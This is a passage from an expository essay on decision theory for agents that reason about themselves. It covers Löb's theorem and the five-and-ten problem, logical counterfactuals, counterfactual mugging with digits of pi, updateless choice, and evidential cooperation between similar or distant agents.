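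4. It would not take the $10. In the logician's sense of "if", that makes the second half of P true as well.

So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much simply by examining the two programs. It doesn't yet follow that P has a proof, but the logician Martin Löb supplied the missing step in 1955. Writing □X for "X has a proof", Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P.

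This can be shown with a self-referring sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so it is also provable that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By assumption, if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the argument proves L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

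P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds one and takes the $5 without making any logical error. There is also a proof that taking the $10 would pay $10, and both statements are true because the agent never takes the $10. The same kind of "if" statement did no harm in the argument about winning $1 billion on a digit of pi, but this agent acts on its proof and gets $5 less than it could have.

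The mistake arises partly because the agent is designed to take the $10 by default and the $5 in response to a proof. An agent that instead looks for any proof about what the two acts yield, starting with the shortest, will find the simple correct one and take the $10. But if the paying program is replaced by one that always makes the same payments but is much harder to analyse, the shortest proof may bypass that program and lead the agent to take the $5 again.

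A real machine can't be certain what its hardware will do, but this uncertainty doesn't always help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth $5 and the right path $10, but a damaged agent also causes $100 of harm. Conditional on going right, the agent expects $10 − $100 = −$90, so it goes left. The formula no longer divides by zero, but the agent is comparing going left with a breakdown when it should be comparing it with deliberately going right.

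People easily choose the $10. Someone who imagines taking the $5 may think "I'd have to be blind", but can still see that they would end up with $5. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a full account of how a reasoner compares an act with the alternatives it will not take, not to predict that intelligent machines will take the $5.

### What else would change if a calculation came out differently

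If an agent knows its own program and will take the $5, then "this program takes the $10" is a false mathematical statement. Yet the agent seems to need to know what would happen if that statement were true in order to choose well. A claim about what would happen if a false mathematical statement were true is called a logical counterfactual.

Ordinary counterfactuals are easier because people have causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. To find out what would have happened if a switch had been up, one replaces the equation for the switch with "up", keeps the other equations, and works out the consequences.

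One equation in arithmetic can't be changed without changing others. Suppose 7 × 8 were 54. Then either 7 × 4 would be 27, or doubling 28 would give 54, or something else would have to change, and nothing in arithmetic determines which. Similarly, a program's output follows from its code, so a different output would require a change to the code or to the rules of computation.

Probabilities alone can't settle which facts to hold fixed either. In an example from *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, someone guesses heads and the coin lands tails. If the person had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails if the result of the toss is held fixed, but heads if the fact that the guess was wrong is held fixed. Suppose the four combinations of guess and result each initially had a probability of 1/4. Then the guess is no evidence about how the coin landed or whether the guess is right,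 so the probabilities give no reason to hold one fact fixed rather than the other. People hold the result fixed because they know that guesses don't affect how coins land. A logical inductor produces credences in combinations of mathematical claims but no causal model of them, and *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* reported, in or before 2018, that nobody had formalised a substitute.

One reader proposed holding the simpler fact fixed, but which fact is simpler depends on the vocabulary. Someone whose basic terms were "the guess" and "whether the guess was wrong" would have to define the result of the toss from them, and would consider that result the more complicated fact.

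The choice of what to hold fixed matters when two programs are similar but not identical. Suppose an agent that takes the $5 believes that another program will very probably do the same. When considering the $10 instead, the agent could assume either that the other program would still take the $5 or that the two programs would still agree. Whether taking the $10 is worthwhile might depend on which assumption it makes.

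### Conditioning on the act

Some theories of choice avoid logical counterfactuals. Causal decision theory can use an ordinary causal model in which the agent's hand picks up a bill and the agent gets the money, and this gives the right answer to the five-and-ten problem. But the intervention changes only one body, so if another machine runs exactly the same program, the model leaves that machine's behaviour unchanged, even though two working copies with the same data can't behave differently. Versions of updateless choice that depend on what would follow if the program gave another output everywhere do need logical counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant suggest treating exact copies as fully under the agent's control and similar agents as less so, but they don't know how this would work in detail.

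A designer comparing a program that takes $5 with one that takes $10 can work out what each earns without supposing anything false, because both programs are possible. The agent itself can't do this because it is already one of those programs.

Evidential decision theory avoids false mathematics in another way, by treating the act as evidence. The agent considers what else it should expect on learning that it has taken the $10, which requires only that its credence in taking the $10 be above 0. An exact copy of the agent causes no difficulty, because evidence about the agent's own choice is also evidence about the copy's.

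Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop this approach into a general mathematical framework. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment but treats itself as outside them all. Their agent instead has credences over whole "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. It predicts both its own actions and the data it will receive, and learns from both. Its prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, and similar agents take less space to describe together than dissimilar ones. The agent therefore treats its own acts as evidence about others, so two copies can cooperate in a game where causal decision theory would have each betray the other.

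The framework needs a prior that gives some credence to the universe the agent is in. This is hard to guarantee when several such agents predict one another. If one agent adds another's strategy to its list of possibilities, its own best strategy may change, and the other agent may then have to change its list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is an idealised predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

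In this framework, an agent treats its own choice much as the mathematician treated her proof, as an event it has not yet observed. The prior covers all computable universes, including ones in which the agent takes the $10, so no act has a credence of exactly 0. This avoids dividing 0 by 0 when calculating an act's expectation, but the cosmic-ray example shows that a well-defined expectation can still be unreasonable.

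Learning may not correct an agent's false belief about an action it doesn't take. The convergence results guarantee accurate predictions only for the strategy the agent actually follows. Suppose taking the $5 pays $5 in every universe the agent considers, while taking the $10 pays $10 in universes with a total credence of 0.4 and nothing in the rest. The expected value of taking the $10 is 0.4 × $10 = $4, so the agent takes the $5. It gets $5, as it would in every one of these universes, so it learns nothing about what taking the $10 would pay.

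An agent that plans ahead would experiment if it expected to face the choice again. Trying the $10 once costs it an expected $1 and gives it a 40% chance of discovering that it can earn an extra $5 in every later round. But if it starts with a credence of 0.01 that the $10 bill pays, one trial costs an expected $4.90 and gains an average of $0.05 in each later round, so it needs more than 98 further rounds for the trial to gain more than it costs.

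A designer can make the agent choose at random on rare occasions that it can't predict, so that it sometimes takes the $10 bill and learns what doing so pays. However, an act can have different results when others don't expect it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer can't foresee the theft and may not hold a single lapse against it, so stealing may be profitable. If the agent routinely steals, the interviewer will see this in the program and hire someone else.

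## Answering a predictor who asks about the case that did not happen

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) poses the best-known problem in which a person has to consider how they would have acted on information they never received. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks a person for $100. The person will get nothing for paying. But the predictor explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given them $10,000 if it predicted that they would pay after tails. The person had not heard of the arrangement before the toss and will never meet the predictor again.

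| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who has seen tails should refuse to pay under both causal and evidential decision theory, but should pay under updateless choice, because paying was the better policy before the toss.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game that doesn't need a predictor with strange powers. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who reasons well about her but can't see her face. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high one,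 an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every game. So when Alice hides a low card, she accepts a 25-cent loss she could have avoided, in order to lose less in the case where she drew a high card.

### Whether to keep to the better plan

Before the toss, the person would have gained by signing a contract that fined them $1,000 for refusing to pay. Someone who would have signed it can get the same result without a contract by being a person who pays. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not wish to replace it with another. A rule that refuses after tails is not, because an agent that used it and expected to be mugged tomorrow would rewrite itself today as one that pays. *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that theories without reflective consistency aren't worth studying, since a machine able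 to change its own rule wouldn't keep such a rule for long.

DiGiovanni rejects that last step. He relies on "time-slice rationality", the philosopher Brian Hedden's (2015) view that a person before and after receiving information counts as two decision-makers. The earlier one should bind the later one if they can. But intending that the later one will pay doesn't bind them, and it doesn't oblige them to pay, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. After tails, the person is certain that no $10,000 is coming. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 only to someone still unsure of the coin's outcome, so citing that figure assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

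Defenders of paying answer that people who discuss the problem are thinking ahead. They know that the coin can land either way and are deciding how to reason, and from that position paying looks better. This is a good reason to decide now to pay in such cases, but a weaker reason to pay for someone who never considered the matter until the coin had landed.

The two sides also use "consistent" differently. Philosophers call a chooser sophisticated if they predict their own later choices and plan around them, and resolute if they adopt the best plan and keep to it. Commenters on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* discuss a sophisticated chooser who refuses to pay. This chooser is consistent in the sense that they foresaw the refusal and so never abandon a plan they made. Wei Dai points out that the refuser would still turn themselves into a payer before the toss if they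 could. This chooser also violates a stricter principle, formulated by Schwarz in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* (2021), that a plan is rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out.

According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the two camps disagree about what decision theory is for. One asks which commitments are best, and the other asks which act is best. Both figures in the table can then be correct answers, but the person still has to hand over the $100 or keep it. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski maintains that people who see no appeal in updateless choice are missing something, though he doesn't claim the theory is perfect.

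A predictor could also reward refusal. Suppose a person may meet either the mugger or a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. If the chance of meeting the rival is p, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Reflective consistency therefore favours paying only when paying has the higher expected value under the prior. Paying does in Nesov's story, because the prior contains only the mugger.

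### A digit in place of the coin

Now suppose the predictor uses the 10,000th decimal of pi, which is 8. It asks for $100 because the digit is even, and says that if the digit had been odd, it would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been even. For someone who has not computed the digit and has a credence of 1/2 in each parity, the policy of paying is again worth $4,950 in expectation.

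The predictor's task is harder with the digit than with the coin. When the coin lands heads, the predictor can find out what an agent would do after tails by running a copy of the agent's program on the observation "tails". When the digit is odd, the predictor has to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even, and no observation corresponds exactly to that case.

The difficulty disappears if the predictor asks only what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even. The predictor can run the agent's program with that message as input and see what it does. The message would be false, but a program can receive a false message without contradiction. An agent that checks the digit for itself is harder to handle. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, one reader points out that such an agent would find the digit odd. What it would do after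 verifying that the digit is even therefore seems undefined. One could imagine that the verification malfunctioned, but the question would then be about a broken agent.

Later in 2009, Nesov proposed that the predictor edit the agent's program, replacing the calculation of the digit with the opposite result. Take the 10,001st decimal, which is 5, and suppose an agent's program computes this digit and pays only if it is odd. The unaltered program pays, but the predictor needs to know whether it would pay if the digit were even. The predictor therefore replaces the calculation with the answer "even" and runs the program again. The program now refuses to pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000. A program that pays when the digit is even, or one that always pays, would get it.

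The edited program is a different program with no contradiction in it, and running it gives a definite result. Nesov points out that we do the same thing when we imagine the coin landing the other way. We replace "heads" with "tails" in the agent's mind and leave the rest alone. He concludes that a logical truth "could" be otherwise in the sense that matters for decisions.

However, the result of a coin toss enters a program at a known place, but the program may calculate the digit in several places or in a disguised form. Nesov thought the meaning of the problem determines which calculation to edit. That is plausible for a distant digit, because little else the program knows depends on it. One reader asked whether Nesov would still pay if the predictor replaced the digit with 0 and claimed that it would have given him $10,000 if 0 had been odd. The parity of 0 is connected to the parity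 of every other number and to the test the program uses to recognise even numbers. Nesov replied that this editing would be harder and much less intuitive, but not different in kind.

A simpler example shows why that reply is doubtful. Suppose 3 × 3 were 8, and consider 13 × 3. A program that does long multiplication would get 38, because it multiplies the 3 by 3 and then the 1 by 3. A program that adds 13 three times would still get 39, because it never calculates 3 × 3. The two programs agree on every multiplication in ordinary arithmetic and differ only when 3 × 3 is changed to 8. What an agent would do if a false arithmetical statement were true therefore seems to depend on how its program is written and where the predictor makes the change, and no fact of arithmetic makes one choice correct.

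An agent that knew the predictor's editing method could arrange its own program to get the reward. Nesov's critic concluded that no rule is reflectively consistent if decision theory has to cover such problems, since different predictors would reward different programs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when we suppose that a program gives an output it doesn't give, and how that affects other statements, though they are not sure these questions are meaningful.

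One suggested solution is for the predictor to compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true in the logician's sense of "if". But if the agent has a simple rule to pay, the first statement has a short proof from the agent's program, while the second can be proved only by first proving that the digit is odd. The predictor would use the shorter proof and conclude that the agent would pay.

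A critic objected that a digit might have a very short proof of its parity, and the agent would then lose the $10,000 through no fault of its own. The reply was that a mathematical fact can stand in for a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. Everyone already knows whether 0 is odd, so nobody would have gained by agreeing in advance to pay. This is a reason to stop the slide somewhere before 0, but it doesn't determine exactly where.

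An agent can also have a reason to pay without supposing that arithmetic could be different. If the predictor runs an edited copy of the agent as a test, an agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is the edited copy. It should then act as if it didn't know the digit. Its doubt is partly indexical, like the hotel guest's. This reason applies only if the predictor actually runs the edited copy.

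### Caring about worlds that could not exist

Someone who computes the digit and then pays gives weight to a case they know to be contradictory. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, Vladimir Slepnev asks whether anyone should do this. In his version, the agent can calculate the digit by the time the predictor asks, so paying because the digit is even may feel like paying because 2 + 2 = 4.

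He still finds it hard to justify refusing to pay. Suppose a program cannot yet compute the millionth digit of pi and has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the predictor, its gains and losses will go to the original program, and nothing matters except whether it pays. Writing a successor that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At a credence of 1/2 that bet is worth $4,950, so the program should write a successor that still pays after proving that the digit is even. To act this way itself, without writing a successor, the program must forever act on its early credences about mathematics, which Slepnev calls a "logical prior".

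A successor sent to buy £4 tickets on the digit should calculate it first and buy only winning tickets. A successor sent to face the predictor may also calculate the digit, but the result must not affect whether it pays. So updateless choice doesn't require ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in reply to Soto and describes learning as reacting to information the way one's past self would have wanted.

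Another reader of Slepnev's essay argued that an agent should refuse to pay after computing the digit. In this reader's view, an updateless agent starts with a collection of possible worlds, and when it sees a coin, it learns only where it is in that collection. When it calculates a digit, the collection itself changes, because some of the worlds were never possible. The agent should then re-evaluate its whole policy, and under the new evaluation paying is worth −$100. The reader admitted not knowing how an agent should balance this evaluation against the earlier one.

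The strength of this argument depends on the comparison. If a quantum event decides the question and many worlds exist, paying $100 gets $10,000 for real people in other worlds. Nesov ruled this out by stipulating that his coin lands the same way in nearly all worlds, so paying after tails benefits almost nobody who exists. With a digit of pi, the beneficiary couldn't have existed. Someone who won't pay to benefit unreal people should refuse both with Nesov's coin and with the digit of pi. Anyone who does pay after Nesov's coin lands tails is already spending money on an unreal case, so they need another reason to refuse when the case is also contradictory.

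### How many tests to run before fixing a policy

The natural starting point for updateless choice about a coin is just before the toss, but a mathematical question has no such moment because a person can always think a little more about it. Demski illustrates this in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* with a predictor who asks whether a large, random-looking number is prime. The agent should be ignorant enough to agree to the predictor's deal, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand it and acts at random.

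Suppose the number has about a hundred digits. If it is not prime, the predictor asks for $100. If it is prime, the predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. If p is the credence that the number is prime, paying has an expected value of 10,000 × p − 100 × (1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above about 0.99%.

| What the agent has worked out | Credence that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
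|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime | 0.43% | −$56 |
| The number is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is not divisible by 3 | 1.30% | +$32 |
| It is divisible by 7 | 0% | −$100 |

The best policy changes from refusing to paying and back to refusing within three easy steps. The agent can't choose where to stop by picking the result it likes best, because that would use the information it is supposed to set aside. There is no mathematical reason to fix a policy at one row rather than another.

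A logical inductor, whose prices improve without any deadline, doesn't solve this problem. If an agent fixes its policy after running the inductor only briefly, the prices may still be arbitrary and the policy may therefore be terrible. If it waits too long, the inductor will already have settled whether the number is prime. Demski therefore calls this way of choosing a policy a messy compromise.

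### When the agent cannot prove that the digit is hard

Another participant in that discussion tried to make the agent's ignorance exact by limiting the length of the proofs it can find. The agent can search only short proofs. The predictor can search medium-length proofs, which are long enough to trace everything the agent does. Settling the parity of the digit takes a long proof, which neither can reach. The payoffs are:

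- −$100 if the digit is even and the agent pays;
- $10,000 if the digit is odd and there is a medium-length proof that "if the digit is even, the agent pays";
- nothing otherwise.

The agent looks for short proofs that a given act would yield one amount if the digit is even and another if it is odd. It adds the two amounts and chooses the act with the highest total. The argument that it will pay runs as follows:

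1. If the agent pays, the predictor can prove this by tracing its search. There is a short proof of that fact, so the agent can show that paying yields −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900.
2. Refusing could score higher only if the agent proved that it would receive the $10,000 anyway. For that to be true, there must be a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even.
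3. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses.
4. Together these would prove, in medium length, that the digit is not even. The model assumes that only a long proof can settle this, so the agent doesn't refuse.

The model's inventor then found a flaw in step 4, which relies on the digit being hard. People looking at the model know this because they stipulated it, but the agent doesn't. For all the agent can prove, there may be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. If there is, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" would follow for every agent, including one that refuses, and the predictor would reward them all.

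The agent can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. If a medium-length proof showed that its axioms were inconsistent, there would also be a medium-length proof of anything, including that the digit is odd. To show that no such proof exists, the agent would have to show that its axioms are free of contradictions up to that length, which short proofs can't do. An agent too weak to find the digit is therefore also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to find. The agent does pay, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

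Demski replied that an agent doesn't need a proof. It could judge from experience, or from the assumptions cryptographers rely on, that a digit is probably hard. Suppose the agent thinks that, if the digit is odd, the predictor has a probability q of finding a proof of this and so rewarding everyone. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × q × $10,000 = $5,000 × q, against $4,950 for paying. Refusing is better only if q is above 0.99, so even a rough guess that the digit is hard is enough to justify paying in the model, but the agent still has to choose how long to think before guessing.

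### Who gains from ignoring what one has learned

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes cases like the mugging from those in which the chooser personally benefits. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the demon has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out the demon's prediction before choosing. If the agent treats the prediction as settled, it will take both boxes whatever the prediction was. The demon knows this, so she leaves the blue box empty and the agent gets £1,000. An agent that had decided to take only the blue box whatever the calculation showed would get £1,000,000.

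Demski calls this an all-upside case because the agent that ignores its calculation ends up richer in the situation it faces. The mugging is a mixed-upside case because the person who pays ends up $100 poorer, and the gain goes to another possible self, who they no longer believe exists. Whether that exchange is good depends entirely on the prior.

The distinction between all-upside and mixed cases matters more for a digit than for a coin. People agree that a fair coin has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, but the right credence in a mathematical claim depends on how much one has already worked out. In an all-upside case, the agent doesn't need to settle on a credence, because the same policy is better at any credence. Demski suspects that the two types of case need different methods, with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and something weaker for mixed ones.

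In a variant of the mugging, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who pay after either result gain $9,900 whatever happens, and people who always refuse get nothing. Someone interested only in their own money can have a reason to pay without caring about the other case. If they expect to act alike in both cases, they can take their own payment as evidence that they would have paid in the other. The variant therefore doesn't prove that it is rational for them to care about the other case. If the predictor asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, it is less obvious that they would act alike, and this explanation becomes weaker.

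### How the predictor chooses its question

A fair coin protects the person from the predictor's motives, because the predictor can't choose how the coin will land. With a mathematical question, the predictor can look through many digits and approach people only about even ones, like the seller who computes a digit before offering tickets on it. Anyone with a policy of paying would then lose $100 each time and never receive $10,000.

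Let s be the prior credence that the predictor picked the digit without regard to its parity. The policy of paying is worth

4,950 × s − 100 × (1 − s),

which is positive if s is above about 2%. At these stakes even a very suspicious person should pay. If the reward were only $150, a fair deal would be worth $25, and paying would be worthwhile only for someone at least 80% confident that the predictor was fair.

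A participant in the same discussion considered a predictor that asks for $1 and claims it would have given $100 if the second prime number had been 4. He suggested asking how the predictor came to choose this statement, rather than how unsure one might once have been about prime numbers. Demski objected to relying on the predictor's beliefs, since nobody should give up $10 for $1 million in a wildly unlikely world just because the predictor considered that world likely. The exchange is worthwhile only if the rewarded case has a probability above about 1 in 100,000 under one's own prior.

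Demski added that an agent might pay even when the predictor's question relies on a plain contradiction, if the predictor drew the statement by a process equally likely to select true and false ones. Before the draw, the agent doesn't know which statement will come up, and that doubt is observational, like doubt about which position in pi a covered die has chosen. Paying whenever the statement is unfavourable can then have a high average payout, even though the agent always knew that the second prime is 3. The predictor still has to decide what the agent would have done if the contradiction had been true, unless it instead compares the agent's responses to different statements.

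### How far back to start

Even with a physical coin, it isn't obvious which earlier viewpoint should count. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. A person who learns of the coin and its result in the same conversation may never have had a credence of 0.5 in either outcome. They have to construct the prior afterwards, from what they would have believed if they had heard only about the coin.

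Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), discusses how far back an updateless agent should go in choosing its commitments. On the strongest view, it should honour every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible time, even before it existed, in case someone examined its program when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would know only what pure reason can establish about the universe. If it also goes back to its early beliefs about mathematics, it may follow a stupid strategy for ever because of an early arithmetic mistake. DiGiovanni has a related doubt about whether any earlier self ever existed that could have made such commitments while ignorant about logic.

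Demski had already described a case in which early beliefs have a lasting cost, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). The predictor returns every week to ask for $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have given $10,000 every week to a person who would have kept paying. The ratio of gain to loss never changes, so an updateless chooser pays forever. After a hundred weeks, they have lost $10,000 for the sake of a case that never happened. Demski expects readers to feel even more uneasy if the predictor uses the same binary digit of pi every week instead of a coin toss.

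In his other example, an agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to act on what they have learned. Suppose the lizards pay $20,000 to those who would refuse the mugger on Earth. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000, while paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. So the agent refuses on Earth, however much evidence it gathers that the lizards don't exist. Agents need broad priors to learn, but a broad prior is likely to include many such worlds.

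Demski suggests that an agent might act on the beliefs it had at an earlier time, which gradually moves forward. An agent that always used its beliefs from a year ago would pay the weekly mugger for 52 weeks, losing $5,200, and then stop. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because its year-old beliefs would never include the latest result. The same rule can apply to a digit of pi, with the year starting when the agent computes the digit.

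Demski considers the objection that any such compromise gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself as fully updateless. He replies that he knows of no proof that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged, and that one with a broad prior might rewrite itself because of its ignorance. He also argues that designers who were unsure which of two priors matched their own beliefs would want a machine to find out rather than keep giving weight to both. This argument supports some learning, but it doesn't determine how long the lag should be.

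In Wyeth's alternative, an agent that follows evidential decision theory uses everything it now knows, including the mathematics it has learned, to choose policies for the future, and changes itself to follow them. It would pay a mugger it had anticipated before the toss, but has no reason to pay one who took it by surprise. The difficulty returns if the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it starts running, when it knows almost nothing. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe chooses single acts rather than policies. Once it has heard the predictor's request, paying loses $100 in every universe consistent with its observations, so it has no reason to pay.

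A commenter on Soto's essay would have the agent learn from its own calculations but remain updateless about observations. The agent would then pay after a coin toss, refuse after computing a digit, and never have a reason to avoid clear thinking. The commenter accepts that it would do badly in a world full of muggings based on digits, but expects these to be rare. Soto is less sure, because bargaining between agents can have the same structure, and agents may then race to commit themselves before thinking. The commenter adds that an agent could protect itself by committing in advance, for example by building another agent that would pay. It would have to do so before calculating the digit, and Soto worries that a commitment made before much thought may be a bad one.

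## Judging what minds one cannot observe will do

Two copies of a program run on separate machines that can't communicate. Each copy must either take $1,000 for itself or have $1,000,000 sent to the other copy, and each cares only about its own money. The program is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and both copies receive the same input. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not helping, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both helped than if neither did.

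Causal decision theory recommends taking the $1,000. Neither copy can affect the other, so taking the money leaves a copy $1,000 richer whatever the other does. If a copy is 1% confident that the other will send the million, taking the $1,000 is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, and sending the million is worth $10,000. Evidential decision theory recommends sending the million. A copy that sends it can be sure that the other does too, so sending is worth $1,000,000 and taking is worth only $1,000.

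The causal calculation gives weight to cases in which the two copies choose differently. Unless a machine malfunctions, those cases are as impossible as an even digit of pi being odd. A causal theorist can reply that the calculation only has to show what each act brings about, and that taking the money brings the copy an extra $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists can add that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. They can't say that about the two copies, because nobody is handing out such rewards, so this case is harder for them.

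If a copy knows its own program and input, its doubt about what the other copy will do is purely logical. A person wondering about an unseen mind is rarely in that position. They may not know whether it exists or how it reasons, which are observational questions. Even if they knew both, they might be unable to work out what its reasoning leads to, which is a logical question.

### How much one choice reveals about another

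Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, measures the link between two choices by a difference between two credences (EDT is evidential decision theory). If Alice can help or refuse, and Bob has the same options, her decision correlation with him is

d(B | A) = P(Bob helps | Alice helps) − P(Bob helps | Alice refuses),

where both credences are Alice's. For the twins it is 1. If Alice thinks Bob has a 50% chance of helping if she helps and a 20% chance if she refuses, it is 0.3. Bob's correlation with Alice uses his credences and may be different.

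The correlation between two similar agents' choices exists only in the beliefs of someone who doesn't yet know what they will choose, so it can't simply be read off a record of past choices. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that people should cooperate with similar opponents because this makes it more likely that the opponents cooperate too. He points out that if someone watched two similar agents make the same choice over and over, the data would show no correlation, because neither choice would ever vary.

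### Two doubts in one number

Suppose helping a distant agent costs 1 unit of value and receiving its help is worth 10. Alice has a credence of 0.2 that the other agent exists, and her decision correlation with it is 0.3 if it does. For an evidential decision theorist, helping is worth

0.2 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 = −0.4

compared with refusing, so Alice should refuse. The observational doubt (0.2) and the correlation (0.3) multiply to give 0.06, and any other pair of numbers with that product would lead to the same choice.

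The correlation can itself contain an observational doubt. Suppose the 0.3 comes from a credence of 1/3 that the other agent reasons much as Alice does, in which case the correlation is 0.9, and a credence of 2/3 that it reasons quite differently, in which case the correlation is 0. The value of helping then depends as follows on what Alice finds out:

| What Alice has found out | Value of helping |
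|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −0.4 |
| The other agent doesn't exist | −1 |
| It exists | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 |
| It exists and reasons as she does | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| It exists, and she has calculated what it will choose | −1 |

If learning that the other agent exists leaves the correlation at 0.3, finding out whether it exists is worth up to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to Alice, because she would then help only in the one case in five where helping leaves her better off.

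Calculating the other agent's choice removes the correlation. Once Alice knows it will help, she gets the 10 whether or not she helps, and once she knows it will refuse, she gets nothing from it either way. Helping lowers her payoff by 1 in both cases, so she refuses. If the other agent calculates her choice and reasons the same way, it refuses too. Both then get 0, when both could have had 9. In the bet on the covered coin, by contrast, knowing the answer in advance was worth £2 and could not make the buyer worse off.

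However, an observation can also undermine cooperation. In a story by Oesterheld, 20 people play a game by post, and each must cooperate or defect without talking to the others. A player who cooperates adds $2 to every other player's winnings, and a player who defects adds $5 to their own. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. Just as one player is about to post a card marked "cooperate", a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right reveals that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player can now expect $7 from defecting and $2 from cooperating, and so defects. The others defect because the postal worker has told them all something similar.

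The damage in these cases comes from learning the other agent's choice, whether by observation or by calculation. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". He recommends an updateless policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker says, for the same reasons that favour paying in counterfactual mugging. In practice, nobody can observe an agent in an unreachable part of the universe, but someone who thinks about its reasoning for long enough might work out what it will do.

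Evidential cooperation between twins works only if they are not logically omniscient. A logically omniscient twin would know both choices before it began to deliberate, so neither choice could give it evidence about the other.

### A shared gene and a shared way of reasoning

One objection to acting on correlations is that some of them seem irrelevant to choice. Oesterheld discusses an example of Yudkowsky's in which a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects the throat:

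| Chance of dying | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Suppose 90% of people who chew gum have the gene, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then about 81% of chewers die, compared with about 20% of non-chewers, even though chewing lowers everyone's risk. Someone who treated their own choice as evidence of having the gene would avoid gum and so raise their risk.

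Oesterheld replies that this link differs from the one between similar reasoners. The gene is a cause that pushes people towards an act, and whether a person has it is an observational question. The link between the twins is logical, because if the program outputs "send" on one machine, it must do so on the other. Under several decision theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent should take the logical link into account and ignore the gene. If one of these theories is right, two equally strong correlations can call for different acts, depending on whether they come from a common cause or a common calculation.

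Evidential decision theory does not make this distinction, but it may still recommend chewing gum. If the gene works by giving people a craving, a person who notices the craving has already learned what they can about the gene. Their choice after reading the study then gives them no further evidence about it, just as wet grass is no evidence of rain to someone who knows that the sprinkler has been on. This defence is less convincing if the gene also affects how people reason about studies.

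### Cooperating with agents nobody will meet

On Earth, people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices provide. Oesterheld therefore applies the argument to a universe so large that it contains a vast number of agents whom nobody here can ever observe or affect. Some of these agents probably face choices similar to ours and think about them in similar ways.

He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can achieve 1 more unit of what they want or, with the same effort, 100 units for agents elsewhere who value things like art and science. An agent elsewhere who cares only about art may live where art is plentiful and could relieve a lot of suffering with little effort. If the first agent helps, that is evidence that others in similar positions help too, so each kind of agent can expect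 to get more of what it wants.

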